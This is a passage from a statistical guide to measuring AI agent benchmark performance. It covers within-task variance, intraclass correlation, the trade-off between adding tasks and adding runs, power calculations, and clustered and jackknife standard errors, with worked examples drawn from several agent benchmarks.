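The table contains enough to estimate how much of the variance lies within tasks. Take DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature, with a mean of 34.4% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points between sweeps. All ten sweeps used the same 500 tasks, so only variation within tasks can move the score. The variance of one sweep's score is therefore V_within/500, and

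V_within = 500 × 0.015² = 0.1125

The total variance of a single run is p(1 − p) = 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.226. About half of it is within tasks, which leaves about 0.113 between them.

With one run per task, the standard error for the population rate is √(0.226/500), or 2.1 points. With ten runs per task, it is √(0.113/500 + 0.1125/5,000), or 1.6 points. Treating all 5,000 runs as independent would give 0.7 points. An evaluator would need about 2,800 tasks with ten runs each, or 5,000 tasks with one run each, to reach a true standard error of 0.7 points. Even 1.6 points may be too low, because the calculation treats the 500 tasks as independent, but they come from at most 12 code repositories.

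Ten sweeps give only a rough estimate of the share of variance that lies within tasks. The variance of ten scores has nine degrees of freedom, so its 95% interval runs from about half the estimate to more than three times it. For this agent, the interval for the share within tasks runs from 24% to 100%. Across the twelve configurations, the same calculation gives shares from 18% to 93%, with an average of 49%. These shares scatter by about 22 points, roughly what ten sweeps would produce if the true share were 49% for every configuration.

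A better estimate uses the results for each task instead of ten totals. Let x = p(1 − p) be the variance within one task. The chance that five runs of the task have mixed results is 1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵ = 5x(1 − x). Since x is at most one quarter, it lies between 1/5 and 1/3.75 of that chance. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, Bjarnason and colleagues report a 52.9% probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds and a 15.5% probability that all five do. Five runs therefore have mixed results on 37.4% of tasks on average, which puts V_within between 0.075 and 0.100, or 33% to 44% of the total. On these figures, ten runs per task leave a standard error of 1.6 to 1.8 points. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the same reasoning gives a share of 23% to 31%.

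Evaluators who only need V_within can estimate it with far fewer runs. Running each of 500 tasks twice gives an estimate within about 10%, while ten full sweeps, with five times as many runs, leave an error of nearly 50% if the estimate uses only each sweep's total score.

### Measurements on other benchmarks

Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on every question in GAIA's validation set, which is enough runs that the bias in their estimator hardly matters. The intraclass correlations were as follows.

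| GAIA level | Questions | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 53 | 0.561 | 0.774 |
| 2 | 86 | 0.662 | 0.745 |
| 3 (hardest) | 26 | 0.304 | 0.629 |

The share of variance within questions ranges from 23% to 70%. The 70% figure deserves little weight because GPT-4o answered only 6.6% of the level 3 questions correctly, fewer than two of the 26 in a typical sweep. The estimate of how questions differ therefore depends on a handful of them. On FRAMES, a benchmark of questions that require an agent to combine several documents, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.71 across models for a random sample of 50 questions.

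The GAIA results also show that running each task 64 times does little to reduce the standard error when there are few tasks. GPT-5 scored 44.2% on the 26 level 3 questions. Treating the 1,664 runs as independent gives a standard error of 1.2 points, but with an intraclass correlation of 0.629, the standard error for the population rate is 7.8 points. Almost all of that error comes from having only 26 questions.

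The small coding agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* was steadier. Its two standard errors from the first section, 1.01 and 1.75 points, imply that 34% of the variance is within tasks. The two sessions differed by 6 solved runs out of 512, about what this estimate predicts, and their success counts per task had a correlation of 0.92. The agent belongs to a programming competition that scores submissions on 58 hidden tasks, and other competitors have resubmitted unchanged agents built on a larger model. Their scores had a standard deviation of 1.56 tasks. One of these agents solved 8 to 11 tasks in each of ten submissions. The formula for independent runs predicts a standard deviation of about 2.8 tasks at that success rate, so the share of variance within tasks is roughly 30%. This comparison is loose because the figure of 1.56 pools six different agents. AI agents also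 wrote the study's analyses and text, with a person approving releases, but anyone can check the results against the published record of every run.

The 54% of variance that Wiedmann and colleagues found between repeated runs comes from a comparison of configurations, so it cannot go into the formulas for tasks. Their results for single tasks are more useful for planning because they show that the noise within a task can vary greatly between tasks. When agents had to predict which DNA sequences start a gene, repeated runs of one configuration had a standard deviation of 11% of the gap between a trivial score and the score of a published specialist model. When agents estimated the distance of galaxies from images, the standard deviation was 85% of that gap. Five runs of the galaxy task left a 95% interval of about ±92%, and a configuration would need well over a hundred runs to match the precision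 that five gave in the DNA task.

The noise also depended on what the agent was told. When Wiedmann and colleagues gave agents a full recipe for the galaxy task, every run that submitted an answer reproduced the specialist's score. Without any help, around 90% of the submitted answers were no better than a trivial one. Some variation also comes from runs that never finish. In a third task, on RNA folding, 72% of configurations submitted an answer in some of their five runs and ran out of time in others.

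There is much less evidence on task families. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, the coding agent's success rate ranged from 7% to 34% across the larger repositories, which had 10 to 24 tasks each. Tasks within a repository vary so much that, even if all repositories were equally hard, the success rate measured on 15 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 9 points. Among a dozen repositories, chance would then produce about the same 27-point spread, though the paper treats it as a firm sign that repositories differ. They may well differ, but measuring by how much would require many more tasks in each.

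### Environment seeds, servers and simulated users

D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, deliberately varied the environment in DigiWorld, a benchmark they built for computer-use agents, which see screenshots and respond with taps and typing. DigiWorld has 15 mobile apps and 387 scenarios, such as sending someone a given sum of money. Each scenario can vary in its user data, visual theme, initial screen and request details, which gives over 3.2 million combinations. In April 2026, they ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro 20 times on each combination they sampled.

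They isolated each factor by comparing results that matched in everything else. Changing a single factor shifted performance by 0.09 to 0.21 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and no factor had the largest effect for every model. These shifts are large, but they don't determine V_env, which also depends on how the change in an agent's success probability is spread across tasks. If every task shifts by exactly 0.09, the variance between two settings is 0.09²/2, or 0.004. If 9% of tasks flip from certain failure to certain success and the rest don't change, it is 0.045. For a shift of 0.21, the corresponding variances are 0.022 and 0.105. The environment could therefore account for anywhere from 2% to 40% of the variance of a run, and some of the measured shift is ordinary run noise.

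In a second experiment, D'Oro and colleagues recorded the actions of a successful run on each task and wrote a script that repeats them without looking at the screen. On the desktop benchmark OSWorld, which resets to the same state each time, the script scored 71.1%, compared with 70.6% for the model that supplied the recordings. On part of MobileWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, the script scored 41.5% and the model 32.7%. On DigiWorld, where the starting state varies, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%. Real agents do look at the screen, but one that has seen similar recordings in training could have part of the same advantage. Repeated runs from one starting state would then give it a narrow error bar around a score that does not carry over to other states.

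Servers and software can act like a seed that all tasks share. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* describes a local copy of the competition's scoring system that passed tool results to the model under the wrong label because of how the model had been named. The runs finished normally, and the scores did not reveal the error. A larger experiment then tested four such differences in the prompts, with 231 tasks and four runs per task for each version, or 4,620 runs in all. The largest estimated effect was a loss of 2.1 points (95% interval −4.4 to +0.4), when the software dropped the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation. The intervals for the four differences include losses of up to 5.1 points and gains of up to 3.5. An effect that large would exceed the noise between sweeps in any configuration that Bjarnason and colleagues tested. The experiment covered only one small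 model.

Servers might also perform better on some days than others, which would add variation between sweeps. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, variation within tasks alone predicts a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.4 points between sweeps, and the observed value was 1.5. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, which ran on its developer's own servers, the prediction is 1.0 to 1.2 and the observed value was 1.1. Neither comparison shows any sign of a day-to-day effect, though ten sweeps would reveal only a large one.

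There is even less evidence on how much variance simulated users add. MM-ToolSandBox does not separate their effect from the agent's own randomness. An evaluator who suspects that the simulated user matters should run each task with at least two simulated users, and at least twice with each, to measure the effect.

### When extra runs stop helping

If an evaluator runs each task K times instead of once, the variance of the estimated population rate falls to this fraction of its former value:

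ICC + (1 − ICC)/K

Running each task more times reduces only the variance between runs of the same task. In Miller's example of evenly spread difficulty, where the intraclass correlation is one third, two runs per task remove a third of the total variance compared with a single run, and four remove half. No number of runs can remove more than two thirds in this example.

Most of the agents above have a higher intraclass correlation than that, so running each task more times reduces their variance less. The table shows how much of the variance remains.

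| Case | ICC | 2 runs | 4 runs | 10 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GAIA level 3 | 0.30 | 65% | 48% | 37% | 30% |
| Miller's evenly spread difficulty | 0.33 | 67% | 50% | 40% | 33% |
| Small coding agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* | 0.66 | 83% | 75% | 70% | 66% |
| GPT-5, GAIA level 1 | 0.77 | 89% | 83% | 80% | 77% |

The error bar shrinks only with the square root of these variances. For the coding agent, running each task four times instead of once makes the error bar 13% narrower and quadruples the cost, and unlimited runs would make it 19% narrower. Doubling the number of tasks makes it 29% narrower.

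For the fixed-task rate, V_task does not contribute and the variance is V_within divided by the total number of runs, so each extra run adds as much information as the one before it. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend several runs per task. This is good advice for finding out which agent does better on those 500 tasks, but it helps much less with claims about software engineering in general.

### Dividing a budget between tasks and runs

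If an evaluator's budget covers a fixed number of runs and suitable tasks already exist, the best plan is to run as many tasks as possible once each, and to repeat tasks only when there are no new ones left to add. Mustahsan and colleagues point out that the run-noise term in the variance depends only on the total number of runs, while the task term shrinks with every additional task. In their example, where the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each.

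This argument treats tasks as free. When somebody has to write and check them, both costs matter. Let a task cost c_task to prepare and a run cost c_run. T tasks with K runs each then cost T(c_task + K × c_run), and the variance of the average is (V_task + V_within/K)/T. Multiplying the two gives a quantity that does not depend on T:

(c_task + K × c_run) × (V_task + V_within/K)

The best K makes this product as small as possible, since it then gives the lowest variance for any given budget. Multiplied out, the product has two terms that depend on K: K × c_run × V_task, which grows with K, and c_task × V_within/K, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, and this gives the rule

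K = √((c_task/c_run) × (1 − ICC)/ICC)

An evaluator should run each task more times when adding a task is expensive compared with adding a run, and fewer times when runs of the same task tend to agree. Survey researchers use the same rule to decide how many people to interview in each district.

If a task costs $200 to write and check, a run costs $2, and the intraclass correlation is 0.5, the rule gives K = √(100 × 1) = 10. The next table shows what a $22,000 budget buys at different values of K when V_task and V_within are both 0.1125, which is close to the first estimate for DeepSWE-preview.

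| Runs per task | Number of tasks | Standard error for the population rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 4.6 points |
| 3 | 106 | 3.8 points |
| 10 | 100 | 3.5 points |
| 30 | 84 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 55 | 4.5 points |

Anything between 3 and 30 runs per task comes within about 7% of the best result. The intraclass correlation isn't known exactly in advance, but the rule gives 15 runs if it is 0.3 and 5 or 6 if it is 0.77, all within that range. A small pilot with two runs per task is therefore good enough for planning.

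Costs vary so much that no single K suits all evaluations. Wiedmann and colleagues estimate that their runs with open-weight models cost between 11 and 42 cents on average, depending on the task, but to prepare each task they had to reproduce the evaluation from a scientific paper. Dozens of runs per task are reasonable when preparation costs so much more than a run. By contrast, a long task might cost $400 to prepare and $100 per run. With an intraclass correlation of 0.66, the rule gives K = 1.4, so one or two runs are enough and the rest of the money should go into new tasks.

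Whatever the rule gives, an evaluator should run at least some tasks twice to estimate V_within, using a new environment seed for each run. Good tasks may also run out, whatever the budget. The project behind *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* began with 579 validated tasks and had used 479 by the end of its experiments. The remaining 100 came from six repositories, with 68 from a single one, so results on them would mostly reflect performance on that repository rather than coding ability in general.

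### How many runs it takes to detect an improvement

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many sweeps of the benchmark each of two agents needs before a real difference between them is likely to show. They ask for 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real difference four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level. If σ is the standard deviation between sweeps and Δ the true difference, the number of sweeps per agent is

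n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ)²

The formula has a factor of 2 because both agents contribute noise. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The values used for σ are the smallest, the median and the largest standard deviation in the data.

| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 sweeps | 36 sweeps | 51 sweeps |
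| 2 points | 2 sweeps | 9 sweeps | 13 sweeps |
| 5 points | 1 sweep | 2 sweeps | 3 sweeps |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. Detecting a difference of two points takes nine sweeps, or 4,500 runs per agent, and detecting one point takes 36 sweeps, or 18,000 runs. Bjarnason and colleagues used about 3,500 GPU-hours for the 40,000 runs of the two models they hosted themselves, or roughly five minutes of GPU time per run. At that rate, detecting two points would take about 400 GPU-hours per agent and detecting one point about 1,600. Bjarnason and colleagues acknowledge that needing this much computation is a problem for academic groups like their own.

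The smallest entries in the table are too low. The formula assumes that σ is known, but an evaluator cannot estimate σ from one sweep per agent, and can estimate it only very roughly from two or three, so the value has to come from elsewhere. Even with ten sweeps, the 95% interval for σ² is so wide that a requirement of 9 sweeps could become anything from 5 to 30. An evaluator can avoid most of this uncertainty by estimating V_within from repeated runs of each task and dividing it by the number of tasks to get σ².

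The calculation also assumes that the tasks stay the same. Its σ includes only the noise between sweeps of the same 500 tasks, so a significant result means that one agent is better on those tasks, not that it would be better on 500 others. The difference between two agents also varies from task to task, and running more sweeps doesn't reduce that part of the error.

In the coding competition, local tests are faster and more precise than official submissions but less relevant. Each team can submit one agent a day for scoring on the hidden tasks. With a standard deviation of 1.56 tasks per submission, *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* calculates that detecting a gain of two tasks out of 58 takes about ten submissions of each agent, or twenty days. A local test with 128 tasks and four runs of each takes three hours, and the difference between two agents' scores has about a seventh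 of the variance it has with one official submission of each. But the official scores of the four agents with enough local runs for a comparison were only 22% to 34% of their local success rates, so the local tasks are evidently much easier.

### When tasks are not the bottleneck

Another way to spend money is on more scaffolds or more benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues studied this with 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks. For a ranking of models on one benchmark, with n_tasks tasks and n_scaffolds scaffolds, their measure of reliability is

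reliability = V_model / (V_model + V_model×task/n_tasks + V_model×scaffold/n_scaffolds + V_rest/(n_tasks × n_scaffolds))

V_model is the variance of the lasting differences between models, which the ranking should reflect. V_model×task measures how much particular models do better or worse on particular tasks, V_model×scaffold measures the same for scaffolds, and V_rest is the remaining variance, including run noise. Task difficulty does not appear, because a hard task lowers every model's score without changing their order.

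Adding tasks does not reduce V_model×scaffold/n_scaffolds. If V_model and V_model×scaffold are equal, even unlimited tasks cannot raise the reliability above 1/(1 + ½), or 0.67, with two scaffolds, or above 0.80 with four. The benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which supplied most of the data, have two or three scaffolds each.

Scaffolds matter a great deal in these data. Hardy and colleagues estimated how well two different scaffolds would agree on the ranking of the same models on the same tasks. The result ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another, where 1 means perfect agreement. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 at its recommended temperature solved 63.5% of the tasks in nano-agent but only 34.9% in R2E-Gym, while DeepSWE-preview scored 3 points higher in R2E-Gym than in nano-agent. Devstral-2 therefore solved about twice as many tasks as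 DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, but the two were practically equal in R2E-Gym. Ten sweeps in only one of the scaffolds would have given a tight error bar without revealing this difference.

The same reasoning applies to benchmarks if the aim is to rank models on many kinds of agentic work. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises the reliability of the ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75, which cuts the error variance by almost three quarters without additional runs. They also estimate that choosing the mix of benchmarks, tasks and scaffolds with reliability in mind could cut the cost of an evaluation by up to 83%. Both figures come from a fitted model that assumes new benchmarks resemble the nine in the data and cost nothing to set up beyond their runs, so anyone who has to build a benchmark from scratch will save much less.

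## Computing a clustered standard error

In the earlier table of four tasks, the standard error for the population rate came from the spread of the task averages alone. The general procedure for computing a clustered standard error is to choose the cluster, average the results within each cluster, compute a standard error from those averages, increase it if there are few clusters, and report it with the number of clusters. This method allows any pattern of correlation within a cluster and requires only that different clusters be independent.

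### Six tasks worked by hand

Suppose an agent attempts six unrelated tasks five times each and succeeds 5, 5, 4, 1, 0 and 0 times. Its success rate is 15/30, or 50%. The formula for independent runs gives a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/30), or 9.1 percentage points.

With the task as the cluster, the six averages are 1, 1, 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0. Their squared distances from the overall average of 0.5 add up to 1.18. Dividing by five, one less than the number of tasks, gives a variance of 0.236. Dividing the variance by six, the number of tasks, and taking the square root gives a standard error of 19.8 points, more than twice the figure for independent runs.

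Miller writes the formula in terms of single results, so that it also covers clusters of different sizes:

SE_clustered = √( SE_naive² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

Here n is the total number of runs, s̄ is their average score, s_ic is the score of run i in cluster c, and SE_naive is the standard error for independent runs. The triple sum covers every ordered pair of different runs within each cluster. A pair adds a positive amount if both runs scored above the average or both below it, and a negative amount if one scored above and the other below. Pairs from different clusters are left out because their scores are assumed to be uncorrelated.

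In the example, every run lies 0.5 above or below the average, so a pair of runs from the same task contributes +0.25 if they agree and −0.25 if they disagree. A task with five successes has 20 ordered pairs that all agree, so it contributes 5. The task with four successes has 12 pairs that agree and 8 that disagree, so it contributes 1. The six tasks together contribute 5 + 5 + 1 + 1 + 5 + 5 = 22. Dividing by 30² gives 0.0244, and adding the naive variance of 0.0083 gives 0.0328. The square root is the clustered standard error, 18.1 percentage points.

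This is slightly less than 19.8 because Miller's formula divides the squared distances by the number of tasks, T, where the usual standard deviation divides by T − 1. When every task has the same number of runs, the formula is otherwise the same as dividing the standard deviation of the task averages by the square root of T. Its result is 9% too small with six tasks and 0.5% too small with 100.

This formula also works for tasks with partial credit, unlike the p(1 − p) formula, which requires every score to be 0 or 1. Miller notes that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models used the p(1 − p) formula for fractional scores too, which tends to make the error bars too wide.

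The triple sum can also be negative. If the agent had succeeded 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2 times on the six tasks, the success rate would still be 50%, but the clustered standard error would be 4.1 points, less than half the naive one. There is no obvious reason for runs of the same task to be less alike than runs of different tasks, so a result like this from a handful of tasks is most likely due to chance. It is safer to report the larger standard error.

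Miller's formula is a special case of a regression formula that economists and medical statisticians use, which goes back to a 1986 paper by Liang and Zeger. Miller derives it by treating an average as a regression with no explanatory variables. Also in 1986, Moulton worked out how far the ordinary formula understates the variance of a regression coefficient when all members of a cluster are equally correlated. For a simple average, his factor is the design effect described earlier. Liang and Zeger's approach does not require equal correlations. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, consider this its main advantage because real clusters seldom have such a simple structure. For example, if an agent evaluation has several runs on each environment seed, the clustered formula needs no estimate of V_env.

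### Two corrections for few clusters

Clustered standard errors from few clusters tend to be too small. One reason is that the formula uses each task's distance from the sample average, which lies closer to the sampled tasks than the population rate does. For an average, the usual correction is to multiply the variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters. With six tasks this factor is 6/5, which raises the standard error from 18.1 points to 19.8.

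The standard error is also an estimate, and with six tasks it is a rough one. An interval that extends 1.96 standard errors to either side ignores this uncertainty. The t distribution accounts for it with a larger multiplier, which depends on the degrees of freedom, here the number of clusters minus one. With five degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 2.57. Stata has used this rule by default for many years. The table shows how each choice affects the interval around the agent's 50%.

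| Method | Standard error | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs, 1.96 | 9.1 points | 18 points |
| Clustered, uncorrected, 1.96 | 18.1 points | 35 points |
| Clustered, corrected, 1.96 | 19.8 points | 39 points |
| Clustered, corrected, t with 5 degrees of freedom | 19.8 points | 51 points |

The last interval runs from −1% to 101%, so it excludes no possible success rate. It is somewhat too wide, because the t multiplier is exact when the task averages follow a normal distribution, and these averages are mostly near 0 or 1. If the evaluator had run each task once and seen three successes in six, the exact binomial interval would be 12% to 88%.

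In that simpler design, with one run of each of six tasks, if the population rate is 50%, the interval with 1.96 contains it in 78% of evaluations and the interval with 2.57 in 97%, so the t multiplier is clearly the better choice. If the population rate is 90%, however, the agent passes all six tasks 53% of the time. The task averages are then identical, so the clustered standard error is zero and both intervals shrink to the single value 100%. Neither correction helps, because both only multiply the standard error.

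### How much clustering widened the error bars on question benchmarks

Miller measured the effect of clustering on three question-and-answer benchmarks, using results from Anthropic's models. In DROP and RACE-H, the questions in a cluster are about the same passage. In MGSM, a cluster is one mathematics problem translated into ten languages. DROP is scored from 0 to 100, so its standard errors are in points, like those of the other two benchmarks.

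| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Squaring the ratio gives the design effect, which implies a rough intraclass correlation of about 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. RACE-H has three or four questions per passage, and a model that gets one wrong apparently gets the others right almost as often as usual. DROP has about 16 questions per passage, and a model tends to get them right or wrong together. Miller concludes that the Llama 3 report's intervals for reading tests are probably too narrow.

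These tests don't involve tools or environments, but the same calculation applies to agents. With an intraclass correlation between 0.5 and 0.8, as in most of the measurements in the last section, ten runs per task would give a ratio between 2.3 and 2.9.

### Whether to cluster, and by what

Economists disagree about how to choose the cluster. A widely used guide by Cameron and Miller (a different Miller), quoted in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017), gives the common advice to use larger clusters up to the point where there are too few of them. Abadie and colleagues object that needlessly large clusters do harm even in big samples, and that one cannot tell from the data alone whether to cluster. The decision depends on how the sample was drawn and on whether the population of interest contains clusters that the sample missed.

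They demonstrate this with a simulated population of 10 million people in 100 clusters. A treatment raises everyone's outcome by 1 in half of the clusters and lowers it by 1 in the other half, so its average effect is zero. From one sample of about 100,000 people, spread over all 100 clusters, they got a standard error of 0.004 without clustering and 0.100 with it. The smaller one was right because the sample included every cluster, which left no uncertainty about unseen clusters. Over 10,000 repetitions, the intervals without clustering had accurate coverage, while the clustered intervals were far too wide. If the 100 clusters had been a small sample from thousands, the larger standard error would have been appropriate, although the data would have looked the same.

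For an agent evaluation, this is the difference between the fixed-task rate, for which the test contains every cluster, and the population rate. Some claims fall between the two. If a company has exactly 20 workflows and tests an agent on 15 of them, the ordinary clustered formula treats the 15 as a small sample from a huge population. When runs of the same workflow nearly always agree, this makes the error bar about twice as wide as it should be.

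The right cluster is therefore the largest unit that a repeat of the evaluation would draw afresh, given the claim.

AISI's ten attempts at The Last Ones support a claim about that one network, so each run is its own cluster and the binomial interval is correct. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* gives a method for computing the standard error of a fixed-task rate over several tasks, and applies it to its own 15 tasks. It divides the variance between repetitions of each task by the number of repetitions, adds up the results, takes the square root and divides by the number of tasks. For the six tasks above, this gives a standard error of 4.7 points, compared with 19.8 for the population rate.

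It is not always obvious what counts as one run. In the same benchmark, each agent designs three libraries per task, and three other agents then write programs with every library, for a total of 2,178 programs. A flaw in a library's design can cause problems in many of these programs at once. The benchmark therefore counts a library and all the programs written with it as one observation, which leaves 45 observations per agent.

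The task is the cluster if the tasks are unrelated and the claim is about tasks of that kind. Evaluators should at least cluster by task whenever they have repeated runs and the claim extends beyond the tested tasks.

METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, uses a suite of about 230 tasks in about 80 families. It computes its own intervals starting from the families, with a method covered in the next section. Clustering by family widens the interval only modestly here because the average family has fewer than three tasks. If the average scores of two tasks in the same family had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would be 25% larger than with clustering by task. With 80 clusters, the t multiplier is also close to 1.96.

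SWE-bench Verified is much harder to deal with. Its 12 repositories supply about 42 tasks each on average, so even a correlation of 0.02 between tasks from the same repository would raise the standard error by 35%. The repositories are also very unequal in size, and nearly half of the tasks come from the Django web framework. As a result, differences between repositories add as much variance to the average score as they would with only four or five repositories of equal size.

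An evaluator with SWE-bench results can reasonably cluster by task instead if they limit the claim to issues in these 12 projects. But many readers take a SWE-bench score as a measure of general programming ability, and for that claim an error bar clustered by task is too narrow by an unknown amount.

MacKinnon and colleagues tested what happens when clusters are too small. They used survey data on a million American teenagers, grouped either into 765 combinations of state and year or into 51 states. They assigned an invented policy to states at random and tested whether it had an effect. A correct test at the 5% level would find an effect 5% of the time. Their tests found one 42% to 62% of the time without clustering, 19% to 32% with clustering by state and year, and 5% to 10% with clustering by state. Clustering by task when repositories matter is like clustering by state and year, which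 is better than not clustering but still wrong. A regression on teenagers is very different from a benchmark, and the size of the error for agents depends on how much repositories differ, which hardly anyone has measured.

Their guide cautions against making clusters too large, because with few clusters the standard error is unreliable and often too small. It also gives a more conservative rule, from Angrist and Pischke's econometrics textbook, of computing the standard error at each plausible level and reporting the largest. Abadie and colleagues would object that the largest can be far too large when the sample includes every cluster of interest. The two positions are compatible if the evaluator first decides which population the claim is about, then reports the largest standard error among the levels that remain plausible.

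### Unequal numbers of runs

Evaluations often end up with more runs of some tasks than others, because runs crash or an evaluator adds runs later. The average can then be weighted by run or by task. Suppose the agent in the six-task example gets 20 extra runs of the first task and succeeds every time. Weighting by run gives 35 successes in 50 runs, or 70%. Weighting by task, which means averaging the six task averages, still gives 50%.

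Weighting by task is usually the better way to estimate the population rate. The number of runs per task depends on the budget, and in use the agent will not meet the first task five times as often as the others. If evaluators know how often each task comes up in practice, they can weight by those frequencies. Weighting by run is more precise only when tasks hardly differ in difficulty. It can also introduce bias when the number of runs depends on the results, for example if an evaluator repeats only the tasks that failed.

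Weighting tasks equally also makes the standard error simple to compute. It is the standard deviation of the task averages divided by the square root of the number of tasks, however many runs each task has. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* weights its 15 tasks equally so that tasks with more programming problems do not count for more.

When each run is weighted equally, adding the extra runs lowers the naive standard error from 9.1 points to 6.5. The clustered standard error, with the few-cluster correction, is 20.7 points. Even that is probably too small, because the first task now supplies half of the runs and pulls the average towards itself, which reduces its own distance from the average.

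The cluster jackknife is a way to reduce this problem. It recomputes the score with each cluster left out in turn, and uses the changes to estimate the variance:

Var = (G − 1)/G × Σ_g (score without cluster g − full score)²

In the original example with five runs per task, the jackknife leaves out each task in turn, which gives scores of 40%, 40%, 44%, 56%, 60% and 60%. The squared distances from 50% add up to 472, and 5/6 of that is 393, so the jackknife standard error is the square root, 19.8 points. When clusters are the same size and the score is a simple average, the jackknife always gives the same result as the corrected formula. With the 20 extra runs, leaving out the first task moves the score from 70% to 40%, and the jackknife gives 29.8 points instead of 20.7.

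The scores computed with each cluster left out in turn are worth publishing in their own right, since they show whether a result depends on a single task or repository. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend reporting them for any estimate of particular interest.

Good evidence for the jackknife comes from economics. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2023) found in extensive simulations that methods built on it can be much more reliable when clusters are few or vary greatly in size. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) applied it to a method for estimating the effects of policies. The jackknife always did much better than the standard approach. Its tests never rejected a true hypothesis much more than 16% of the time, though that is still too often for a test at the usual 5% level. The highest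 rates occurred when only a few clusters had received the policy.

### Seeds that several tasks share

When tasks share environment seeds, two runs may be correlated because they have the same task or because they have the same seed. Two-way clustering allows for both:

Var = Var(clustered by task) + Var(clustered by seed) − Var(clustered by task-and-seed combination)

Pairs of runs with the same task and seed appear in both of the first two terms, so the third term subtracts them once. Clustering only by the combination of task and seed would wrongly treat runs of one task on different seeds as independent.

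The earlier table has four tasks, two seeds and five runs on each. If all the tasks used the same two seeds, the variances with the few-cluster correction applied to each term are 0.0383 by task, 0.0225 by seed and 0.0214 by combination. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives 0.0394, so the standard error is 19.9 points, compared with 19.6 for clustering by task alone.

Two seeds are too few to conclude from this small change that the shared seeds did not matter. MacKinnon and colleagues base the t multiplier on whichever dimension has fewer clusters. With two seeds there is one degree of freedom, so the multiplier is 12.7 and the half-width of the interval is about 250 points. Two-way clustering needs a reasonable number of seeds as well as tasks. Subtracting the third term can even make the estimated variance negative, so some researchers leave it out, which gives a wider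 error bar.

The theory of two-way clustering is also less settled than that of one-way clustering. Giving each task its own seeds when designing the evaluation is much easier, and clustering by task is then enough.

### How many clusters are enough

When clusters are similar in size, the two corrections quickly become unimportant as the number of clusters grows. The table compares the corrected interval with the uncorrected one, which uses a critical value of 1.96.

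| Clusters | t multiplier | Corrected interval is wider by |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.78 | 58% |
| 6 | 2.57 | 44% |
| 12 | 2.20 | 17% |
| 20 | 2.09 | 10% |
| 80 | 1.99 | 2% |

Miller's paper gives neither correction. They would make practically no difference for its benchmarks of 250 or more clusters, but agent evaluations often have far fewer.

The number of clusters needed for a trustworthy corrected interval depends on the data. Economists sometimes name 50 as the minimum, but MacKinnon and colleagues reject any fixed number. In very favourable cases the corrected formula is fairly reliable with 20 clusters, and in unfavourable ones it can fail with 200. The worst cases have one dominant cluster. In a simulation where one cluster held half of the data, tests at the 5% level rejected a true hypothesis more often as the number of other clusters grew, approaching 50% of the time with 201 clusters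 in all. Very small clusters are harmless, so a sample with 25 large clusters and 15 tiny ones behaves like one with 25 clusters.

Rare results also make clustered standard errors unreliable. In the test from the first section, two of the 100 tasks fail every time. The corrected clustered interval for the failure rate is −0.8% to 4.8%, while the exact interval is 0.2% to 7%. A hundred clusters would be plenty for a success rate near 50%, but here only two contain any failures.

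*Don't use the CLT in LLM evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), the ICML paper that warned against the normal approximation from the central limit theorem (CLT) on small samples, also tested clustered intervals. It simulated evaluations with 2, 6, 20 and 60 clusters of about five results each. With few clusters, the clustered intervals contained the true rate too rarely. Of the methods compared, only a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate had the right coverage for every number of clusters. The clustered intervals used a multiplier of 1.96 and no correction, so the t multiplier would probably have made up part of the shortfall, except in samples where every run succeeded or every run failed.

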